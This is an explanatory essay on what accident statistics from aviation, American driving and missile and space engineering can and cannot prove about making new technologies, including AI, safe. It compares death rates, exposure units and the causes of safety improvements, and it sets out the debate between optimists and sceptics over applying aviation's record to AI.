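# What the safety records of aviation, driving and other high-risk engineering show about new technologies, including AI

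## What is a safety record, and what is it asked to prove?

A safety record compares the number of accidents a system has had with how much people have used it. Airlines, road authorities, nuclear regulators and armed forces all keep such records, and in a few dangerous activities the number of accidents has become very small. Airline flight is the best-known case. The first person to die in an aeroplane accident was killed in 1908, five years after the Wright brothers first flew. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the number of aeroplane accidents worldwide since then at more than 89,000. Yet Mykel Kochenderfer, who teaches aeronautics at Stanford University, told an audience that an airliner at 30,000 feet is now one of the safest places to be (Stanford, 2025).

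People who build or regulate other technologies cite this history as a precedent, lately often for artificial intelligence. In one week of September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, held up the American air-safety agencies as models for his industry (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026), and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (The Straits Times, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*). How useful the comparison is depends on what a safety record can establish.

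### Counting accidents and counting use

A count of accidents means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the accidents were counted. Suppose a courier has had two collisions in 160,000 miles of driving, and a student has had none in 2,000 miles. Dividing accidents by exposure gives the failure rate, which for the courier is one collision per 80,000 miles. A student with the same failure rate would still have about a 97.5% chance of driving 2,000 miles without a collision, so the student's record is almost no evidence that the student drives more safely.

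Exposure can be measured in miles, flights, hours or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and the unit matters when comparing figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles more than 44,000 flights a day. According to *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, FAA airspace has averaged about one fatal accident a year over two decades, or one per twenty million flight hours. At 44,000 flights a day, that is roughly one fatal accident per 16 million flights. Both figures are right, but comparing either with a figure for cars requires converting them to the same unit.

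Scholars have also left out the denominator. From the 1980s, a group of organisational researchers studied hazardous operations with long records of safety, which they called high-reliability organisations. One of them, Karlene Roberts, proposed that an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, objected that nearly every organisation still in business would pass this test, since one can imagine a disaster at any second of the day. They wanted accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time. By that measure, landing on aircraft carriers, a favourite example of high reliability, has a relatively high accident rate.

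### Reliability is not safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires over a stated period of use. A car that fails to start on one morning in 500 has about a 61% chance of starting on every one of 250 working mornings (0.998^250). Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A car with no mechanical fault can still poison a household if someone leaves the engine running in a garage under the bedrooms.

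Engineers learned this in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. The Air Force kept its Atlas F missiles in underground silos, each with a lift to raise the fuelled missile to the surface for firing. The designers chose the lift's counterweights only for that upward trip. In a test, however, the crew had to lower the missile, still full of fuel, to drain it. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) quotes an Air Force handbook's account of the first attempt. The drive held the load for all but the last five feet, then the missile fell, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. The drive was the part that let go, but a flawless new copy would have faced the same load. The lift met its specification, which didn't cover lowering a fuelled missile.

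Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service, though not all from this cause. Investigators found so many deficiencies that the Air Force retired the missile rather than pay to modify it.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system used to persecute people can do great harm because it is accurate. Weather-prediction models are often wrong, but aviation copes with their errors because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. Dobbe follows Leveson in concluding that safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, including people and procedures, rather than of any single component.

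The airline figures describe aircraft together with their crews, controllers, mechanics, inspectors and accident investigators. Anyone who applies the figures to another technology has to say which of these that technology also has.

### Three claims

"Flying is safe" can support three different claims, which need different evidence.

One claim, attainment, is that people can bring a dangerous activity down to a very low failure rate. A single good example is enough to show that this is possible. Kochenderfer's example is a pair of models, one of the Wright Flyer of 1903 and one of an early commercial airliner. Only a few decades separate the two aircraft, and the improvement took a long run of testing and risk-taking. Few people dispute that aviation has done this.

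Another claim is that people can keep a low rate once they have reached it. A record covers the past, and the work that produced it can lapse while the figures still look good. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket put a military satellite into a useless orbit, a loss of more than $1.2 billion including the rocket. According to Leveson, the programme office had decided it could cut back safety and assurance work once the rocket was in operation. Its risk analysis considered only problems seen in earlier launches. The analysts rated the software step that caused the loss as low risk because it had never given trouble before.

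The last claim is about transfer: that one system's record tells us something about another system. NASA had decades of experience with earlier spacecraft when it launched the Mars Observer in September 1992. It lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines over eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, grants that NASA learned a great deal from the earlier probes and that the mission would have failed sooner without them. But NASA had not learned enough for a probe that differed from all of them. Transfer therefore comes in degrees, so it isn't enough to ask whether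 an old record is relevant to a new system.

Safe flights, however many, are evidence that another technology can be made safe only if it resembles aviation in whatever made flying safe. The argument "We made aeroplanes safe, so we can make this safe" starts with attainment, which is what people have achieved with aeroplanes, and ends with transfer, which is a claim about a different system. The shift is easy to miss because the whole sentence sounds like a remark about what people can do.

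### Four ways to be new

A system is novel if its design, task, surroundings or maker differs from those behind the safety record someone cites. Each of these differences makes it harder, in a different way, to apply that record to the new system.

Nearly everything carries over to a new version of an existing design, but the change may affect parts that nobody expected it to. In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna. The lander could then receive no correction, and NASA never regained contact with it.

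A machine's safety record covers only the conditions it has operated in, even if the same machine is later used in new ones. The researchers who admired aircraft carriers watched them in peacetime, when a captain can easily cancel flying in bad weather, which is often impossible in war. Dulac and colleagues suspected that combat makes carriers less safe, but they found no statistics comparing war with peacetime. The incidents they offered instead (a ship running aground, a warship shooting down an Iranian airliner) were not landing accidents. The effect of war on carrier flying is therefore still unmeasured, as the effect of moving a system into new conditions usually is.

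A new maker can copy a design without acquiring the habits of the organisation that built up its safety record. Aviation partly solves this problem by passing lessons between companies. Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how, after one crash, Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330 and A340 aircraft, while other manufacturers tested their own probes in icy conditions. The article objects that American regulators treat a driverless-taxi company's failures as a problem for that company alone. If they do, each newcomer starts with little more than its own experience.

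A new kind of technology changes how things go wrong, so the safety record of the older technology covers the wrong kinds of accident. Leveson gives the examples of fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and "glass cockpits", in which screens replace dials. She writes that accident rates rose on the first aircraft to have them and that pilots began to make different types of errors. This happened to experienced manufacturers in the industry with the best safety record.

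The four often occur together. A driverless car replaces the driver with a new kind of technology, usually from a company that has never sold a car. It also gets regular software updates and moves into new cities.

### The hopeful argument and the doubtful one

The hopeful argument is that flying was once deadly, people made it safe, and they can do the same with AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument in a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it, and nobody will build a superintelligent machine that way either. Airliners became safe, he said, through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the process. In a passage that *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces,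 LeCun expects AI to improve by "iterative refinement", with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

Altman's version emphasizes learning. He told his audience that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", and that the industry's job was to learn from each one quickly. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’* reports that he later said he was not equating recent AI incidents with plane crashes, but hoped that learning from small accidents might spare the industry large ones. Jonathan Zhang, president of the Singapore AI Association, goes further. He told The Straits Times that AI can compress a journey that took aviation most of the twentieth century, because everyone already knows the destination. The aviation record cannot support this added claim about speed by itself, since aviation's own progress was slow.

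Sceptics argue that flying became safe in ways that AI cannot copy. Yudkowsky argues that engineers get things right by building, failing and building again, and would manage far less with only one attempt. If an AI system became capable enough to kill everyone, its first serious failure could also be the last, however many harmless failures had come before. Older engineering experience also supports the sceptics. Leveson describes commercial aviation's method as "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers investigate each accident, change the design and carry on. It works well there because airliner designs change slowly. The US Department of Defense stopped using the method as its main defence against accidents because it judged it too costly for missiles and unacceptable where nuclear weapons were involved.

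Critics of Yudkowsky reply that the earlier steps are still useful even if the last one is dangerous. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Yudkowsky's defenders in the same thread say that he never denied this, and that the dispute is over whether people will learn enough. If so, the two camps disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems will transfer to stronger ones.

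Sociologists had a similar argument long before AI. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and where problems spread faster than operators can react. High-reliability researchers responded by citing air traffic control and aircraft carriers, complicated operations that seemed to have very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues disagree with both. They point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft well apart, which removes the features that worried Perrow. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups, and engineers can often remove the hazard or simplify the design instead.

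Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best analogy for AI at its current stage, and he wants a regulator modelled on the FAA. He adds that the most powerful systems may come to look more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* summarises an essay by David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before leaving the company. Robinson argues that AI laboratories lack the layers of safeguards that airlines and nuclear plants have, and need to adopt them.

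Robinson's point, like many appeals to aviation, does not depend on AI ever becoming as safe as flying. Sophia Hatz found something similar in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which examines 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics object that AI differs from nuclear technology because it has uses across the whole economy, is hard to detect and changes fast. Hatz accepts these differences, but finds that they often don't undermine the way the comparison is used, for instance as a warning about what failed. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, treats aviation's past partly as a warning too. He told The Straits Times that aviation learnt through accidents, and advised AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe before building their safeguards.

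## How low have accident rates fallen in driving and in airline flight?

The claim that low accident rates have been achieved is the easiest to check of those people draw from the safety of flying, because airlines and road authorities have counted deaths for generations. Their counts show that death rates have fallen very far. The rates also depend on who counts the deaths and what they divide them by, and for a single year these choices can make more difference than the change from the year before.

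### Airline passengers since 1968

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, has tracked the risk to airline passengers for many years. He divides deaths by boardings, counting one boarding each time a passenger gets on a flight. He prefers this to deaths per mile or accidents per flight hour because it estimates a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) reports the results of his latest worldwide update, written with Jan Reig Torra.

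| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

From the first period to the last, the risk fell by a factor of 39. Barnett puts the pace at about 7% a year, which halves the risk every decade. The decline was uneven, with the risk falling by 42% between the second and third periods and by 66% between the fourth and fifth. The number of deaths fell too, although far more people now fly. Cirium, an aviation data firm, counts about 680 passenger deaths a year in the 2000s, 304 a year in the 2010s and 137 a year in the five years to 2024.

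The world figure combines countries with very different risks. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by their safety records. The first includes the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Australia, and the second includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Turkey. In both groups, about one passenger died per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. In the rest of the world, the risk was 36.5 times that of the first group, or roughly one death per 2.2 million boardings, which is a little worse than the world average for 1998–2007. Those countries also roughly halved their risk in the latest period, but they are not catching up with the others.

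Rates this low depend on very few crashes. The two leading groups had 153 passenger deaths in five years, 123 of them in the China Eastern crash of 2022. One more crash of that size would have raised their rate from one death per 80 million boardings to one per 44 million. Without the China Eastern crash, the rate would have been about one per 400 million.

### Three fatal accidents or eight

Two counts of fatal airline accidents in 2025 seem hard to reconcile. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents more than 370 airlines, counted eight in 38.7 million flights, or one per 4.8 million. The aircraft manufacturer Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* reports three in 35.2 million flights, or one per 11.7 million.

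The IATA and Airbus figures differ mostly because they cover different aircraft. IATA includes turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, if they weigh at least 5,700 kg at take-off. Airbus counts only jets that carry more than 40 passengers, nearly all of them Western-built. Excluding turboprops reduces IATA's count of fatal accidents from eight to four.

Airbus describes all four of those accidents in its account of the year but counts only three in its rates. It leaves out the deadliest, the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787 shortly after take-off, which killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus excludes sabotage, terrorism, military action and suicide, and it holds back any crash that investigators have not yet classified. The Air India investigation was still open when Airbus published.

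Excluding turboprops and deliberate acts is defensible. Turboprops made fewer than a tenth of the flights in IATA's data but had half the fatal accidents, so a reader interested in large jets has reason to leave them out. A deliberate act also shouldn't count against the safety of the aircraft. But Airbus reports a fall from 0.12 fatal accidents per million flights in 2024 to 0.09 in 2025, and most of that improvement would disappear if the Air India crash were included, because the 2025 rate would be 0.11.

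IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, down from 54 in 2024, but fatal accidents rose from seven to eight and deaths on board from 244 to 394. Two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of the 394 deaths. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists another 35 people who died on the ground or in other aircraft, but excludes them from its fatality risk.

IATA also revises its figures for past years. It first put the 2024 accident rate at 1.13 per million flights, according to *IATA Annual Safety Report 2024* on the website of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. A year later it gave the 2024 rate as 1.42, after revising both its definition of an accident and its data on flights. The 2025 rate of 1.32 is therefore lower than the revised 2024 figure but higher than the original. IATA counts an event as an accident if it causes more than $1 million in damage, a threshold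 it has not raised since 2005. Because of inflation, milder events now count, so the real improvement is larger than the series shows.

Barnett and Reig Torra's series includes deliberate attacks, which Airbus leaves out, but excludes infections. They estimated separately that Covid-19 transmission on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. That is about 1,700 deaths a year, or about eight times IATA's ten-year average of 208 deaths on board a year.

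None of these choices reverses the long-term trend, because they change the accident rate by a factor of two or three, while the rate has fallen by a factor of 39. They matter when someone uses "the airline accident rate" as the standard for another technology. There are several such rates, and the gap between the strictest and the most lenient is larger than the gain from many safety improvements.

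### A century of American driving

By 2024, the latest year with an official count, the death rate on American roads had fallen to about a twentieth of its 1921 level. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives 24.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921, 10.89 in 1940, 5.06 in 1960, 3.35 in 1980, 1.53 in 2000 and 1.19 in 2024. A vehicle-mile is one vehicle travelling one mile.

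The early figures are rough. For 1923, the Federal Highway Administration gives a rate of 21.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, while *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, gives 18.65. Government and council figures still differ, with the council reporting 42,789 deaths for 2024 and the government 39,254. The council uses death counts from national health statistics, while the government's crash census includes only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

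Progress has also been much slower on the road than in the air. Between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, the worldwide risk of death per airline boarding fell by a factor of 39, while American road deaths per mile fell by a factor of 3.3. The lowest annual road death rate on record is still the 1.08 per 100 million vehicle miles of 2014. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which is close to the 2014 level after a sharp rise in between.

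Road deaths in the US have fallen most when measured per mile, because Americans drove 60 times as far in 2024 as in 1921. The number of deaths tripled over the same period. PBS notes that deaths per person were almost the same in 1997 as in 1921, although deaths per mile had fallen by 91% since 1925. When a technology's use grows faster than its failure rate falls, the total number of failures rises even though each use is safer. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that both rates fell between 1975 and 2024, by 44% per person and 64% per mile.

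People inside vehicles have had most of the benefit from recent improvements in road safety. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and others outside an enclosed vehicle made up 20% of US road deaths in 1996 and 38% in 2024. Their deaths rose from roughly 8,400 to 14,800, while deaths inside vehicles fell by more than a quarter.

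The American road death rate is well above what other countries have achieved with similar cars. Great Britain had 1,602 road deaths in 2024, or 0.47 per 100 million vehicle-miles, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*. At that rate the United States would have had about 15,500 road deaths that year, some 24,000 fewer than it did. The American rate is also high relative to population. David Zipper's *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (2026) reports almost 12 American deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, more than twice the figure for Australia or South Korea. Rates vary about as widely within the country. In 2024 Massachusetts had 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.82.

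### How much driving is as dangerous as one flight?

The familiar claim that flying is hundreds of times safer than driving is based on deaths per mile traveled. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) quotes a ten-year comparison in which occupants of American cars and light trucks died at 595 times the rate of scheduled airline passengers, per passenger-mile. Measuring risk per mile favors aircraft because a longer flight adds many miles but little risk of the most common types of accident. In IATA's data for 2025, these were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, aircraft leaving the runway and damage on the ground, which happen during take-off, landing and ground handling.

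Driving and flying can be compared by deaths per mile travelled by each person. In 2024, 22,713 people died inside American cars and light trucks. The U.S. Department of Transportation gives occupant death rates of 1.05 per 100 million vehicle-miles for cars and 0.63 for light trucks, which combine to about 0.78. If the average vehicle carries 1.5 people, the rate is 0.52 deaths per 100 million person-miles, or one death per 193 million person-miles.

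In the two leading groups of countries, one passenger dies per 80 million boardings, according to Barnett and Reig Torra. A flight there is therefore as dangerous as traveling 2.4 miles by car in the United States (193 ÷ 80). The equivalent distance is 14 miles for a flight at the world average risk and about 88 miles for one in the remaining countries.

Comparing the risks per trip or per hour requires more assumptions. The table assumes that a car trip covers 10 miles at 30 miles an hour and that a flight covers 1,000 miles in two and a half hours. It gives the risk of death in an American car as a multiple of the risk on an airline flight, so a number below 1 means the flight is more dangerous.

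| Unit of exposure | Flight in the two leading groups | Flight at the world average | Flight in the remaining countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per mile | 410 | 71 | 11 |
| Per hour | 31 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Per trip | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

In the leading countries, flying is safer than driving by every unit, but the factor ranges from about 400 down to 4 depending on the unit. At the world average, driving is safer per trip, though flying would be safer if the assumed car trip were 15 miles instead of 10. The last two columns also somewhat understate the relative safety of flying, because they compare airlines from many countries with American roads, whereas a traveller in one of the remaining countries would use the local roads.

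The rate per mile is the best comparison for someone deciding whether to drive or fly 1,000 miles, because the distance is the same either way. The rate per trip is better for judging how dangerous an ordinary drive or flight is, and the rate per hour suits comparisons with other ways of spending time. All three leave out people outside the vehicle, who account for far more of the deaths on roads than in aviation, so none of them measures the full harm of either technology.

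Comparisons of driving and flying depend as much on the kind of harm counted as on the unit. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* reports 42.2 injuries per 100 million miles in cars and trucks in 2023 and 0.004 in aeroplanes, a ratio of about 10,000. But it describes only the air injuries as serious, so part of that ratio comes from comparing different kinds of injury.

### Who has the low rates

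Safety records differ widely between kinds of flying, even within one country. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports that no one died on a scheduled American airline in 2024. General aviation, which is mostly private flying, had 300 deaths on board and 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, or one per 139,000 hours. That rate is more than 100 times the long-run average for FAA airspace, which is one per twenty million hours. Private pilots share their airspace and regulator with the airlines, so neither can be enough to produce an airline's safety record.

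The differences between regions are nearly as large. By IATA's count, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights over 2021–2025, while North Asian airlines had 0.18. Road deaths have declined in rich countries but not in poorer ones, according to a report in *The Lancet* covered by Fortune (2026).

Airlines in the leading countries have therefore achieved low accident rates. It took about half a century to cut the risk of an airline flight 39-fold and a full century to cut the American road death rate 20-fold. Many people who fly or drive today still face accident rates that the leading countries last had decades ago.

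## What brought the accident rates down?

Aviation's oldest way to cut accident rates is to find out why an aircraft crashed and then change every other aircraft of the same type. On 10 January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up after leaving Rome and fell into the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board. Investigators could not work out why, so the fault remained in the Comets still carrying passengers, and on 8 April another broke up after leaving Rome. The authorities then stopped all Comet flights, and investigators found that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners until the metal cracked. Airliners have had oval windows ever since. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, tells the story in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010).

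Engineers use the word "fatigue" for this kind of cracking under repeated loads. In a presentation to accident investigators, the FAA (2011) traced the changes in its fatigue rules largely to particular accidents, and highlighted those of the Comets in 1954, a Dan-Air Boeing 707 in 1977 and an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in 1988. It is hard to say how much each change lowered the accident rate, because many other things changed in the same years.

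### Learning from crashes that almost happened

People can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from a crash, without anyone dying, if someone reports it. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The airline also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots.

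The FAA set up its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. It could penalise pilots for the mistakes it asked them to describe, and the pilots' union said no scheme would work if the FAA received the reports. NASA, which cannot penalise pilots, took over in 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and the FAA gives people who report limited immunity. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. Pilots were presumably making the same mistakes under both schemes, so having NASA receive the reports probably explains much of the difference.

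More safety reports do not necessarily lead to fewer deaths. The closest thing to a measured effect on deaths comes from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry body that looks for the main causes of fatal accidents and agrees on remedies. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reports that two national commissions called in 1997 for an 80% cut in the accident rate within ten years. The risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

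SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes the whole reduction to the team's measures, while NHTSA (2016) also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. NHTSA's account seems right. The worldwide risk was already halving every decade, according to Arnold Barnett's figures. At that pace, American airlines' risk would have fallen by half anyway, so the team's measures account for at most the further drop from half to about a sixth of the original level.

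Reports also prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* argues that people in aviation often ignore warnings that a particular crash will eventually happen.

### Backups that fail together

Airliners carry more engines than they need to stay in the air, and several hydraulic systems to move the control surfaces. Engineers call this redundancy, and part of its appeal is mathematical. If each of two engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100 million.

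That calculation holds only if the engines fail independently. If one engine failure in every hundred has a cause that stops both engines, the chance of losing both is about 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million, which is a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. A third engine would barely help, because the shared cause would probably stop that one too.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects examples of such common-cause failures. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted once the aircraft had glided below the ash. Airlines had thought losing all four so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996 the guidance computer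 of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason within milliseconds of it, so the rocket lost both and broke apart.

Backups can also make people overconfident. The space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals at each joint, and NASA's managers relied on the second seal when they launched *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986. The first seal failed, which caused the second to fail too. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues use this case to argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

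### Barriers against known accidents

Some equipment is designed to prevent one familiar kind of accident. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that fatal crashes of this kind are 87% less frequent on third-generation jets, which introduced terrain warnings and better navigation displays, than on the second generation. Flight-envelope protection is software that limits the pilot's commands so that the aircraft stays within safe speeds and angles. In the same report, fatal accidents from loss of control are 90% less frequent on fourth-generation jets, which have this software, than on the third generation.

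Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells fourth-generation jets, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of software from other differences between old and new aircraft, such as which airlines fly them and how their crews are trained. But the record covers 257 million flights by the end of 2023, and better airlines alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The comparison is also compatible with Leveson's observation that accident rates rose on the first aircraft with computerised controls, because she was describing their early years, while Airbus averages over ten years at a time.

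### Seat belts, roundabouts and breath tests

Road safety has relied more on measures that affect everyone at once than on investigating individual crashes. The 39,000 deaths a year on American roads don't each get a full inquiry, but crashes are so common that researchers can estimate what each measure achieved.

Charles Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for the US road safety agency, estimates that these technologies saved about 613,000 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts account for more than half. A lap-and-shoulder belt cuts a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore a belt. States then began to pass belt laws, and about nine in ten Americans now wear one. Changes to the vehicle's structure protect people without requiring them to do anything. Kahane estimated that steering columns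 that collapse in a crash, instead of being pushed into the driver, saved about 80,000 lives.

Road design can make crashes less violent. Cars move slowly and meet at shallow angles at a roundabout, instead of risking the full-speed side-on collisions possible at a crossroads. Bhagwant Persaud, Richard Retting and colleagues studied about two dozen American junctions that had been converted to roundabouts and found that injury crashes fell by roughly three-quarters.

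Drink-driving laws aim to change how drivers behave. Britain set a legal alcohol limit and introduced roadside breath tests in October 1967. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries fell by about two-thirds on weekend nights, when people drink most, and hardly changed during commuting hours. This is good evidence that the law caused the fall, since better cars or roads would have helped commuters too.

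Seat belts and collapsing steering columns do not protect pedestrians, which helps to explain why people inside vehicles have had most of the benefit from safer roads.

### Why testing was not enough

Downer argues, at length in *Rational Accidents* (2024) and more briefly in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), that we should expect airliners to be much less reliable than they are. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion flight hours, on average, between failures. Nobody can test for that directly, because a single copy would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead test parts for shorter periods, then calculate the reliability of the whole system, taking redundancy into account.

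The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, and the tests only approximate flight. To check whether an engine can withstand a bird strike, testers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire and at what speed.

Small mismatches like these hardly matter for a machine that may fail once in 10,000 hours. But moving from 99.99% to 99.999% reliability means allowing for events that happen once in 100,000 hours, and each further nine means allowing for events ten times rarer. Downer calls this the "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, something that nobody thought to test is very likely to matter.

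Yet airliners seem to meet the target, judging by their years of service. Downer's explanation is that regulators in effect rely on the record of earlier aircraft rather than on the official method. They check that the changes are small and assume that the new aircraft will do about as well. Manufacturers reached that performance slowly. Millions of flights exposed faults too rare for any test to find, investigators traced each fault, and engineers corrected it. Designs also changed so little that the corrections stayed useful. This matters because most lessons are about details, such as how metal cracks around one arrangement of rivets, and a new design makes them worthless.

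Downer's best evidence for the last part is how long manufacturers waited to adopt attractive technology. Computerised controls and composite materials promised to save fuel by reducing weight, but manufacturers put them in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. His counterexample is Concorde, which broke with the standard design in almost every respect, made only about 50,000 flights, and had a fatal crash in 2000. One crash is weak evidence for an accident rate, but it does show that Concorde's previous 24 years without a fatal accident had proved little about its safety.

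The account's central term is somewhat vague. Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the engineers are. That may be true, but if composites and computerised controls both count as small changes, it is hard to say what would count as a large one. Airbus credits some of the largest safety gains to such new technology.

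Stable designs cannot explain everything either. A passenger in the most dangerous group of countries faces 36.5 times the risk of one in the safest group, though airlines in both groups buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Downer addresses the reliability of the aircraft itself, so the roles of crews, maintenance and air traffic control need a separate explanation.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

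On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling off at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu when 18 feet of the cabin roof tore away. The rush of air carried a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and everyone else survived.

Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would do little harm. Tear straps divided the metal skin into panels ten inches square. When a crack reached a strap, it was supposed to change direction, so that a flap of skin opened and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, based on the damage a broken engine blade might do. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. It also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it had planned for, without producing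 a major crack, but the Aloha aircraft's fuselage failed after 89,680 flights.

The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. It came from an early batch in which the glue between overlapping sheets of skin often failed to stick. Salt water seeped into the joint and corroded it. The rivets then carried a load meant for the glue, and tiny cracks grew at many neighbouring rivet holes. The cracks suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the tear straps did not stop it.

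Downer calls this an epistemic accident, an accident caused by a false belief that engineers had good reason to hold. (In his later work he calls it a "rational accident".) He argues that the warning signs were visible only in hindsight, because nobody knew what the small cracks meant.

The FAA's official history, *Boeing 737-200*, makes the accident look much more avoidable. Operators first reported corrosion in these joints in 1970, and Boeing stopped using the design in 1972. By 1987 airlines had found fatigue cracks at several joints, and Boeing recommended inspecting all of them. The FAA required inspections at only two, and Aloha's aircraft failed at another.

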